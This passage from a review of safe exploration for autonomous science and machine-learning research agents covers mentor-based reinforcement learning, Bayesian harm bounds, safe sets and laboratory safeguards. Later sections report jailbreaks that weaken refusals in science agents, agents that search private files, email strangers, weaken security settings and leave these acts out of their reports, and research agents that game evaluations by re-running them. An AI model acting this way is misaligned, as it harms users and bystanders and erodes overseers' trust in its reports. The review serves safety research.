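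An agent that simply maximizes expected reward doesn't have this problem, because it can decide that a test is no longer worth the reward it gives up. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns ½. Another earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If it fails in round 100, the probability that it will never earn anything rises to 102/103, and further tests give up more reward than they are likely to gain.

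Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor act. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. Because it can expect to learn only a finite amount in total, it defers less and less, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a small simulated environment with irreversible changes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and several agents designed for long-run optimality. But when Mentee acts by itself, it maximizes expected reward, so it may still accept a small chance of disaster for a larger expected gain.

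### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst case. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until their combined probability exceeds β.
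2. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of these models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor's result beats the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise, it follows its own plan.

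Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody defined the event in advance. For any event E in a broad class, the agent's list of world models includes a copy of the true model that matches it until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No data can distinguish the two before E first happens, so the copy's probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. As long as the copy is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks for help.

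The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee at all. To get 99%, β must be 0.99999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because those results may greatly increase the probability of the true model before the agent starts acting alone.

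The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The theorem applies to good and bad novelties alike. This is a serious drawback for a research agent, since the first synthesis of a useful compound is also unprecedented. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid unknown disasters would probably leave many of its most interesting experiments to the mentor. Such an agent also isn't practical to build, because the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

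### Trusting whatever an adviser might do

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) relies on an adviser who never takes an action that does permanent damage. Any action the adviser might take is therefore safe, so the agent only needs to know which actions those are and doesn't have to judge the danger itself.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser's habits. At regular intervals, it picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that the adviser would never take that action. If so, the agent lets the adviser choose instead.

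Suppose the agent wants to add three doses of catalyst, but under one remaining hypothesis the adviser never adds more than two. The agent therefore delegates the decision to the adviser. If the adviser adds three doses, that hypothesis is false and the agent drops it. The agent can then add three doses itself in the same situation, unless another remaining hypothesis rules this out.

Kosoy requires that, in every state, the adviser has more than some minimum chance of taking the best action. A safe adviser can therefore perform poorly and the agent can still approach the best possible reward. The bound on the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so planning 10,000 times further ahead raises it about tenfold. The bound grows faster with the number of hypotheses, and going from 10 to 1,000 hypotheses multiplies it by more than 1,000. The method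 also assumes a finite number of states, but the exact same situation may never recur in a laboratory.

### Putting a limit on the chance of harm

A Bayesian agent could also estimate the danger of each experiment and refuse those that are too risky. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) asks how to do this when one of the agent's theories is true but nobody knows which. Going with the majority of theories fails if the true one is in the minority. The highest risk that any theory predicts is always at least as high as the true risk, but refusing every experiment that is too risky under any theory would rule out almost everything. The agent therefore also has to consider how plausible each theory is.

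Suppose the reactor agent has three theories about a batch at 87 °C:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of a rupture if true |
|---|---|---|
| One reaction only | 90% | 0.1% |
| A slow second reaction | 8% | 2% |
| A fast second reaction that produces gas | 2% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.45%. If the third theory is true, this understates the danger about 40 times.

When the data are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues find the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, and use its prediction as the upper limit on harm. Here that is the third theory, so the limit is 60%. With enough data, the true theory becomes more probable than any other. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does, so the limit is never below the true theory's prediction. The theorem doesn't give a general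 figure for how much data is enough.

A research agent's data are not independent, because it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. The bounds for this case rely on a weaker fact, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The agent can therefore set its limit to the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory whose posterior is at or above that level. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and δ is 0.1, the level is 1%, and the limit is still 60%. With δ = 0.5, the level is 5%, which excludes the third theory and reduces the limit to 2%. But the guarantee for that limit is only 50%, and in practice nobody knows the true theory's prior.

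These bounds also require accurate posteriors, which are very hard to calculate for a rich set of theories. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes training neural networks to approximate them, with a prior that favours simpler theories. He considers missing theories the most serious danger. Wrongly including an alarming theory only makes the agent too cautious, but leaving out a true one may make it confidently wrong. Sampling theories from the network won't reveal the omission, since the network almost never produces the missing theory. Bengio suggests making sure the network covers every theory in the scientific literature. That would help with known hazards, but not with hazards nobody has thought of.

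The methods make different demands on the prior:

| Method | What the prior must include | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Every computable world and the mentor's true policy, with a finite expected amount to learn | A mentor trusted not to cause the disaster |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The true world, its gloomy copies and the mentor's true policy | A mentor trusted not to cause the disaster |
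| Delegation (Kosoy) | A finite list in which one hypothesis is right about both the world and the adviser | An adviser that never does permanent damage |
| Harm bounds (Bengio and colleagues) | The true theory, with a probability above zero | Data that carry information about harm |

### Keeping a way back

Some harm comes from reaching a state that the agent can't leave, even if the state itself is safe. A rover can sit unharmed at the bottom of a crater and never get out. In a reactor, a polymer might stay liquid at 90 °C but set around the stirrer as soon as the agent lowers the temperature.

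*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as keeping the ability to return. Its method considers only policies that it can guarantee are safe in this sense, and favours those that explore most. It may miss the best safe way to explore because it considers only some of the safe policies. In experiments that included exploring Martian terrain, the method explored better than classical methods.

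Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement is about whether the agent can return from the states it visits. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds a safety limit for each step and uses a Gaussian process to predict which steps will satisfy it. The agent visits a new state only if it can get there and back safely.

A test on a 120 by 70 metre area of Martian terrain, with a crater and a hill, shows why the agent needs to check both safety and the ability to return. The full method explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version that ignored the return journey soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether the rover could return allowed it to go anywhere, because the terrain model contained a route back from every state, whether or not that route was safe.

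A builder still has to decide what state the agent must be able to return to. Nearly every experiment uses up some material, so an agent that had to restore everything exactly could do almost nothing. It makes more sense to require that the agent can return to a working reactor with its safety systems intact. The steps for returning must also be safe under the conditions the experiment creates, which the agent can only predict before it starts.

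### What mentors can't provide

Mentors make mistakes, and these methods can let the agent repeat them. Kosoy's agent treats everything the adviser might do as safe, so it can permit the adviser's harmful habits. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only events that have never happened before, so once the mentor has caused a small leak, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing another. People therefore need to label the mentor's mistakes and remove them from the examples the agent follows.

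Asking also takes time. With one input and a million rounds, the later method by Plaut and colleagues asks at random in about 3% of rounds. At five minutes per question, that is about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. With ten inputs, it asks at random in 53% of rounds. The rate of random questions stays the same throughout the run. The agent also asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar, which tends to happen most often early on. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with existing data to reduce the number of questions about unfamiliar situations, and good laboratory records might serve that purpose.

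The reactor agent should ask its mentor before it starts heating a batch, because a busy mentor may not reply in time and pausing in the middle of a reaction can be dangerous.

The most difficult case is an experiment that the mentor doesn't understand. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions, because it is so complicated and unfamiliar, but may still fail to recognise the danger if the agent proposes it. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask "What would you do here?" than "May I do this?" A chemist who would never have thought of a strange 40-step procedure might still approve it after checking each step separately and finding nothing wrong.

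However, asking only what the mentor would do limits the agent to things the mentor might do. The agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter can outperform their mentors by choosing better among those things, but their guarantees don't make it safe to do something no mentor would try. If the mentor doesn't know what to do, the agent should treat that as a reason to abstain. People can then look for other evidence, for example by running the reaction in a quantity too small to hurt anyone even if all of it reacts at once.

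## Exploring safely in laboratory science

In a chemistry or materials laboratory, an experiment is a recipe that sets the ingredients, temperatures, flow rates and times. Many self-driving laboratories already use Gaussian processes to choose recipes. Safe exploration can use the same models, but someone first has to decide what each term in its theory means for the laboratory's equipment.

### From a recipe to a safe set

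| Term | In the laboratory | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment x | Settings such as temperature, concentration, flow rate and solvent | The sample may not be at the temperature the agent set |
| Safety function g(x) | Distance from a limit on pressure, temperature or gas concentration | A harm without a sensor doesn't appear in g |
| Safe seed | A recipe with a safe record on the same equipment and materials | A new batch of an ingredient can make the record out of date |
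| Distance d(x, x′) | Difference between settings, measured on a common scale | Some choices, such as solvents, have no natural scale |

The first problem in the table is common. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) point out in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* that the surface a film grows on can be at a very different temperature from the heater's setting, and that the difference can change as the equipment ages. If a heater starts running 5 °C hot, an agent that repeats its trusted 80 °C recipe is working at 85 °C. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend recording the state of the instruments and repeating reference experiments to check whether old and new results are comparable.

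Measuring distance also causes problems because programs usually rescale every setting to run from 0 to 1. If the permitted temperatures run from 80 to 140 °C, a change of 6 degrees is a distance of 0.1. If someone extends the range to 200 °C, the same distance covers 12 degrees. Unless they also double the Lipschitz constant, every certificate then extends twice as many degrees, although nobody has learned anything new about the reaction.

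For solvents, the usual encoding treats every pair as equally different, so methanol is as far from ethanol as it is from water. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe models that learn better distances by placing solvents with similar results close together. But distances learned from yields are a poor guide to safety, because two solvents can give the same yield even if only one of them forms explosive peroxides in storage.

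### Where similar recipes stop behaving alike

Wakabayashi and Otsuka say it is often reasonable to assume that nearby recipes give similar results when the settings are continuous, such as temperature, pressure, flow or composition. This assumption is most plausible while the reaction and its phases stay the same. Many automated laboratories stay within such limits. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop systems such as A-Lab and RoboChem as working on narrow tasks within fixed procedures.

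Thermal runaway breaks the assumption even though only the temperature changes. A reaction that gives off heat speeds up as it warms, while the cooling system removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. Suppose the heat output doubles with every 10 °C, and the heat the reaction gives off at exactly 80 °C is enough to keep the mixture 2 °C above the coolant. Ignoring the gradual consumption of ingredients, the mixture settles at these temperatures:

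| Coolant | Mixture, above coolant | Average increase per degree since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 2.4 °C | – |
| 90 °C | 6.1 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 92 °C | 8.0 °C | 0.9 °C |
| 94 °C | 13.0 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 95 °C | Never settles | – |

The edge is at about 94.1 °C, and the slope grows without limit as the coolant temperature approaches it, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough for the whole range. This is worse than the second reaction in the earlier reactor example, where a large enough constant existed.

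It's safer to set a known limit well before the steep part. For example, chemists can measure the heat output of a small sample beforehand, calculate where the edge should be, and forbid coolant temperatures above 84 °C. At that temperature, the reaction gives off about a quarter as much heat as at the edge. The agent can then explore below 84 °C, where a moderate Lipschitz constant is reasonable.

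Phase changes cause similar problems. A small drop in temperature may make a dissolved product start to crystallize and block a tube, and the pressure behind the blockage then depends more on the pump than on the temperature. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give an example of abrupt change in battery research, where interactions between electrolyte ingredients can make cell performance jump.

Models built from decision trees can represent such thresholds better than a smooth Gaussian process. However, their uncertainty estimates usually come from how much the trees' predictions differ, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that these estimates may be misspecified. SafeOpt's proof doesn't cover tree models, so an agent that switches to them may predict better but lose its safety guarantee.

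A new reagent is the hardest case because past results may not apply to it. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives the example of bleach, which is benign alone but hazardous in some combinations. Testing bleach and an acid separately wouldn't reveal that mixing them can release chlorine. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* adds that machine-learning models often extrapolate poorly to unexplored chemistry, and that an agent could create hazardous conditions by trusting them too much. The agent should therefore treat a new reagent as a new problem with its own safe seed. That seed might come from a chemist's advice and a very small test.

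### What laboratories do in practice

Before the search starts, people in laboratories usually rule out temperatures the equipment can't withstand, impossible compositions and mixtures they know to be dangerous.

When nobody knows the limits in advance, many laboratories train a second model to predict the probability that a recipe will work. The agent can weight recipes by this probability, as in ordinary constrained optimization, or reject every recipe below a minimum probability. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend a minimum when failures are dangerous, expensive or hard to recover from. The minimum has to apply to the probability of meeting all the limits together, because a recipe with a 90% chance of meeting each of three independent limits has only a 73% chance of meeting all three.

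In most of these examples, breaking a limit produces a poor material and hurts nobody. In one campaign to grow silicon films, the optimizer raised the growth rate while keeping five measures of film quality within acceptable ranges. In another, which grew films of the magnetic oxide SrRuO₃, each failed film used up only one run, and the optimizer gave it the worst score seen so far. After 35 runs, the optimizer had produced films of that type with the best electrical quality yet reported.

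Such low stakes may explain why safe Bayesian optimization has had little visible use in these laboratories. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe it briefly in their discussion of constraints, but the laboratory examples in that discussion use known limits or learned predictions of feasibility. These examples are only a selection, so they don't show what share of self-driving laboratories use methods with safety guarantees.

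Language-model agents are beginning to replace the optimizer. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match a target spectrum, without human intervention. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 matched three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and failed to match the third within 48.

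The agent began each campaign with equal amounts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid alone. Going straight to the extremes is an efficient way to learn about dyes, but with reactive chemicals it would be almost the opposite of safe exploration. The prompt hid that the task involved colours, so the agent couldn't have used chemical knowledge to judge the danger. The only limit in the test was a fixed total volume, which was enough to keep it safe with food colouring.

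### Filters, interlocks and human approval

Other safeguards can still catch problems after an agent chooses a recipe. The software that runs the instruments can check that they are calibrated and available, and hardware interlocks can stop a run when a reading goes out of range. Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise recording such stops separately from failed syntheses, because otherwise the agent may mistake a faulty sensor for a bad recipe, or a bad recipe for a faulty sensor.

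Some of the ideas for these safeguards come from self-driving cars. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares automated laboratories with self-driving cars and argues that safety must become a priority as laboratories automate more kinds of chemistry, with possible accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Safe-SDL* (2026) borrows the "operational design domain", a written description of the conditions in which an automated car may drive. For a laboratory, the description sets limits on temperatures, pressures, robot positions, chemical combinations and the order of steps.

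SafeOpt certifies a recipe before the run, whereas Safe-SDL also checks the state of the laboratory while the recipe is running. Let h be the current pressure margin. A filter, called a control barrier function, lets the agent's command through only if

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where the builder chooses γ. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 0.4 bar per minute when it is 4 bar, and by 0.1 bar per minute when it is 1 bar. If the agent asks for heating that would use up 0.6 bar per minute at a margin of 4 bar, the filter makes the smallest change that brings the rate down to 0.4. The system therefore slows down as it approaches the limit and never crosses it.

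That guarantee requires a correct model of how the reactor responds to each command, and cooling strong enough to carry out the correction. For a new reaction, such a model may not exist. The filter then has the same problem as a safe set, except that the unknown is the reactor's response rather than the safety function.

Before a command reaches the equipment, *Safe-SDL* also requires the system to reserve the equipment, simulate the step and check the result against the limits. If any stage fails, the system aborts and rolls back, as a database does when a transaction fails. However, a software rollback cannot separate two liquids that have already reacted, and the simulation covers only the reactions that someone included in it.

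Another safeguard is human approval. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, recommends that people who understand the experiment approve all plans and executable code, and that the system block any later changes. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for formal safety cases and documented limits when robots work unattended. In early 2025, according to SCI, one researcher placed most laboratories at the two lowest of five levels of automation, where robots do not yet manage whole experiments.

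Approving each recipe becomes impractical as automation increases. Qin and colleagues' system made 288 mixtures in about 24 hours. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would have had to work for 24 hours without a break. A ban on changing plans after approval would also prevent the system from using each result to choose the next recipe. People can avoid both problems by approving a range of settings and the rule for choosing among them. A safe set is one way to define the range, if people also approve the assumptions the agent uses to extend it.

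### Harm that no instrument records

All these safeguards depend on what the system can observe. *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control* (Peng, 2026) lists things that chemists working by hand may notice but never write down, such as colour, the texture of a precipitate, a clogged tube or the age of a reagent. Some of this information is lost when a robot takes over.

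Peng proves that better software can't make up for a missing measurement. Let Y be everything the agent has recorded before it acts, T the unknown quantity it needs to match, and a its action, which can depend only on Y. Let m be the average value of T given Y. Then

E[(T − a)²] ≥ E[(T − m)²],

where E means the average over all cases. The right-hand side is the risk floor. The proof has three steps:

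1. Write the error T − a as (T − m) + (m − a).
2. Once Y is known, m − a is a fixed number, while T − m averages zero. Their product therefore averages zero too.
3. The average squared error is then E[(T − m)²] + E[(m − a)²]. The second part can't be negative, and it is zero when the agent chooses a = m.

The same argument gives the value of an additional measurement. If m₁ is the best prediction without it and m₂ the best prediction with it, the measurement reduces the average squared error by E[(m₂ − m₁)²]. An instrument whose readings never change the best prediction is therefore useless for a decision, however precise it is, but a crude instrument can be useful if it detects something the others don't.

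In Peng's simplest example, a hidden condition determines which of two opposite actions is right. In a laboratory, suppose a catalyst is equally likely to be dry or damp, and no sensor can tell which. A dry catalyst needs 10 °C more heat than the standard recipe, and a damp one needs 10 °C less. The agent does best to keep the standard temperature, which gives a squared error of 100 every time. More batches, a better optimizer or a perfect thermometer won't lower this error.

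If the agent adds a moisture test that is right 80% of the time, the best prediction becomes 6 °C in the direction the test indicates. The prediction is then off by 4 °C in 80% of batches and by 16 °C in the rest, so the average squared error is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 256 = 64. The reduction of 36 equals 6², which matches the formula.

But the largest error has risen from 10 to 16 °C. If the reactor ran away whenever the temperature was more than 12 °C too high, the agent would have been safer without the adjustment. The harm came from minimizing average squared error when large errors were much worse than small ones, not from the measurement itself, which the agent could have ignored. Peng's framework allows other measures of loss, and a laboratory should choose one that reflects the damage an error would do.

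Peng turns the theorem into an audit that people can carry out before they let an agent run by itself:

1. Define the target, the time at which the agent must act and the cost of an error.
2. List only the information available to the agent before that time.
3. Estimate the agent's risk with this information, and the risk with an ideal or near-ideal measurement. The difference is the gap.
4. For each measurement the laboratory could add, estimate how much of the gap it would close, and note its cost, delay and effect on the sample.
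5. If the gap is tolerable, let the agent run. If an affordable measurement closes enough of it, add that measurement. Otherwise, slow the process down, change the target or restrict what the agent may do.

For the catalyst, the risk is 100 without a moisture test and 0 with a perfect one. The test that is right 80% of the time lowers the risk to 64, and one that is right 99% of the time would lower it to 4. If the more accurate test takes a day, it helps only when the batch can wait that long.

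In Peng's main chemical test, a computer program ranked candidates for 1,000 target molecules. For acetaminophen (paracetamol), it ranked two separate fragments, phenol and acetamide, above the drug itself; their combined numerical description resembled the drug's. Adding basic chemical checks, such as whether the atoms form one connected molecule, put the correct target first in 998 cases. The program without these checks failed all 1,000 by design, so the test shows that the audit works in a case built for it. In a more informative exploratory analysis of real records from iron–gallium–palladium alloys, adding X-ray data on crystal structure improved predictions of magnetic response over those based on composition alone.

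The audit is possible only for harms that someone measures, because steps 3 and 4 need some record of the harm itself, even if it comes from a slow laboratory analysis of a few samples. If no one has thought to test for a solvent vapour, for example, there is no gap to estimate. It therefore makes sense to install some sensors unrelated to the agent's objective. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes stations with ordinary, depth and infrared cameras that monitor for fires, injured workers and missing protective equipment, all of which an agent that measures only yield would miss.

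### Do science agents refuse dangerous requests?

Language-model agents can refuse a task because of its purpose, a safeguard that ordinary optimizers lack. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a research agent around this idea. One monitor screens each request, another watches discussions between the system's agents, a third checks the use of laboratory tools, and a reviewer checks the finished paper. Their benchmark has 240 risky research tasks in six fields, plus 120 tasks involving 30 simulated instruments.

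On 20 biology tasks, GPT-4o gave two existing systems an average safety score of 2.45 out of 5 each. SafeScientist averaged 3.30 without its request monitor and 4.83 with it. But the version with the monitor rejected 90% of the tasks, and each rejection automatically scored 5, so the two tasks it accepted must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor. The reported 35% improvement in safety matches the rise from 2.45 to 3.30, so it doesn't depend on these rejections. All the tasks were risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would block ordinary research.

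The instrument tests are closer to laboratory work. With an ordinary user, 43.3% of the agent's instrument commands were safe, and the tool monitor raised this to 50.0%. When a malicious instructor pushed for dangerous settings, the monitor raised the safe share from 5.8% to 47.5%. Even with the monitor, about half of the commands were unsafe in both cases. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so newer ones may do better. The tests used fixed rules to detect unsafe commands. In a real laboratory, the same rules could check each command before it runs and block every violation they recognize, whichever model the agent uses.

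Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests after developers build it into a science agent. They gave four GPT models 50 requests to make chemicals more harmful, first with each model alone and then inside each of five agent systems. Some requests were direct, and others came from PAIR, an adaptive attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. A direct request counted if any of three attempts produced one.

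| Model | Direct, model alone | Direct, in the five agents | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, in the five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

GPT-6-Luna's rate for direct requests stayed low in all five agents, but the adaptive attack worked more often in each of them. Greater scientific ability doesn't seem to explain the changes. With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent raised the rate for direct requests from 2% to 72%, while accuracy on 50 difficult science questions fell from 62% to 28%. Another agent, STELLA, raised accuracy to 76% and left the rate for direct requests at 2%.

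Access to tools doesn't explain much either. When Lee and colleagues switched off the Biomni agent's tools, the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 56% to 60%. They don't yet know which parts of the agents weaken refusals.

GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would work, so the percentages measure willingness to help more than real danger. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per request, but the increases for GPT-5.5 are far too large to dismiss as chance. A laboratory should test the complete agent it plans to use, and retest it after changing the model, instructions or tools.

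### What refusals and safe sets each prevent

Suppose someone asks the reactor agent to make a poison at 70 °C, where the reactor is safe. A safe set based on pressure would permit every batch. The agent can prevent the harm only by recognizing what the product is for, which requires no experiment. Refusal is therefore a more useful safeguard than a safe set when the danger lies in the product or in the knowledge gained.

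Suppose someone asks for an ordinary polymer with the coolant at 95 °C, just past the threshold for thermal runaway. The purpose isn't suspicious, so a model that has no information about this reaction has no reason to refuse. A safe set would exclude the temperature because there is no evidence that it is safe. If its assumptions hold, a safe set also gives a stated failure probability, whereas a 98% refusal rate on a benchmark doesn't guarantee anything about the next request.

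The two safeguards also fail in different ways. Rewording a request can get past a refusal, as it did in the adaptive attack, but it can't change a pressure limit that separate software enforces and the agent can't edit. A safe set computed with the wrong Lipschitz constant can include a dangerous recipe even when the user is honest.

The laboratory needs to screen each new recipe as well as the original request, because the agent chooses most of the recipes itself. A search for a better solvent can lead to a toxic one that nobody asked for. The screening needs to cover both the recipe's settings and its expected products, and if nobody can predict the products, the laboratory needs to send the recipe to a chemist.

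## Exploring safely in automated machine learning research

Some machine learning experiments only change numbers, such as the learning rate, in a fixed training program. In others, the agent writes code, uses tools such as a web browser, or trains a new model that people will later use. The theory of safe exploration applies fairly well to tuning numbers but poorly to programming and training new models.

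### Tuning the numbers in a fixed program

Suppose the agent may change only the batch size, the number of examples the program processes at once. The processor has 80 GB of memory, and the safety function g is the memory left at peak use. Memory use is roughly a fixed amount plus a fixed amount per example, so harm is linear in a known feature, the batch size. If 8 examples use 30 GB and 16 use 42 GB, each further example uses 1.5 GB, and the agent can predict that 40 examples will use 78 GB. The existing configuration is a safe seed, the agent can measure memory use exactly, and a mistake crashes only one run.

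The learning rate is harder, even in the simplest training problem. Let c be the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends around its minimum) and η the learning rate. Each training step multiplies the error by 1 − ηc. If c = 10, a rate of 0.19 multiplies the error by −0.9 and a rate of 0.21 multiplies it by −1.1. After 100 steps, the error has shrunk by a factor of more than 30,000 at 0.19 and grown by a factor of nearly 14,000 at 0.21. An agent that measured only the final error would need an enormous Lipschitz constant.

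But the growth per step, |1 − ηc|, changes by at most c per unit of η. If the builder defines safety as g = 1 − |1 − ηc|, a smoothness constant of 10 is enough, and the agent can stop a bad run after a few steps. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so the constant needs a margin. Still, choosing a different safety measure can sometimes make a smoothness assumption usable when it seemed unworkable.

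### Changing the code

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to lower the test error of a small language model. The agent can edit the training script, run commands on a shared cluster, download data and delete its old files to free space.

The agent's clean-up script deletes the folder "runs/old". If the agent removes the last four characters of that path, the script deletes every run in the group's storage, including 5,000 files that belong to other people. Let g be 10 minus the number of other people's files lost, with a threshold of 0. The original script has g = 10 and the edited one has g = −4,990, so a valid Lipschitz constant must be at least 5,000/4 = 1,250 per character. With that constant, the agent can certify edits to the original script of only up to 10/1,250 = 0.008 characters, so it cannot certify any edit.

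Counting characters can also overstate how different two programs are, because renaming every variable changes hundreds of lines without changing what the program does. A distance based on the program's behaviour would be better, but somebody would still have to find a valid constant for it. SafeOpt also needs a list of possible experiments to check, and nobody can list all the programs an agent might write.

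| Assumption | Tuning numbers | Editing code and using tools | Training a model for others to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Difference between settings, often on a logarithmic scale | The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect | Similar-looking training data can produce different behaviour |
| Smoothness | Reasonable with a suitable measure of safety | One changed line can alter everything | Researchers have tested it for a few behaviours and model sizes |
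| Safe seed | The existing configuration | A script with a safe record, but only with the same files, permissions and services | The model before the new training |
| Slack | Unused memory or budget | None for a forbidden action | Distance from the limit on a safety test |
| Observed harm | The program usually reports it at once | Damage can look like success | It may appear only after release |

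Slack doesn't work for code because many of the harms are all-or-nothing. An agent that spends less on computing than a baseline can use the savings on later experiments, but it still shouldn't read a private file, even after a thousand runs without a violation.

### What happens when a file is missing

An agent's safe record also covers fewer conditions than it seems to. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, with and without simulated ordinary faults. Four faults affected the local computer, such as a missing file or a refused permission, and three affected the web, such as a page that no longer existed. Nobody tried to trick the agents or asked them to do harm. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour, and experts who checked a sample agreed with 96.5% of its category labels.

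In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault (64.9%), the agent showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. Some agents searched through unrelated private files, emailed strangers or weakened security settings. Among 406 successful runs without a fault, the same method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

Unsafe behaviour went from very rare to more common than not when one file or web page was missing, even though the model, instructions and task stayed the same. Hundreds of safe runs are therefore good evidence of safety only for runs in which everything works.

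The agents also left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully. In one run, a web address returned an ordinary page instead of a dataset. The agent read the page's code as if it were a table, calculated statistics from it and reported a successful analysis. An optimizer that learned only from final reports would count that run as evidence that the method was safe and useful.

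The 64.9% isn't an estimate for everyday work, because all those runs contained a fault and several agents had full access to their computer. But missing files and denied permissions are routine on a research cluster. Raising the models' reasoning effort didn't reduce the problem, and five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common in more capable OpenAI models, although Jha and colleagues had fewer runs for that comparison.

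Faults made runs two to three times longer, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer still. Stopping an agent after a set number of steps might therefore prevent some harm, but in a preliminary analysis it also prevented a lot of useful work. A narrower rule seems better. If a step fails because of something outside the agent's own code, the agent may retry it with the same permissions, or stop and report the fault.

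### Harm that appears after training

A training run can finish without incident and still produce a model that deceives its users. Here g describes the model's later behaviour, which people can only sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Tests before deployment can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that these tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then turned the failures into new tests and found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs.

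In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied agents that propose training runs. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each agent wrote up its method before seeing any results, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test examples. The leading methods reduced all ten faults, even on a test where no agent had tried to improve its score.

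The evaluator rejected a method for loss of general ability only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the old model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a loss of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

That rule treats a model as acceptable until the data show otherwise. It may be fine for a modest loss of ability, but for a safety limit, a model should be rejected unless the whole interval is on the safe side. SafeOpt uses the same rule.

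A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent re-ran the same method in the hope that noise would raise its score. Doing this with a safety test would be dangerous, because an unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. This is another reason why a single failure probability should cover every attempt by every agent.

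### Giving up on good ideas too early

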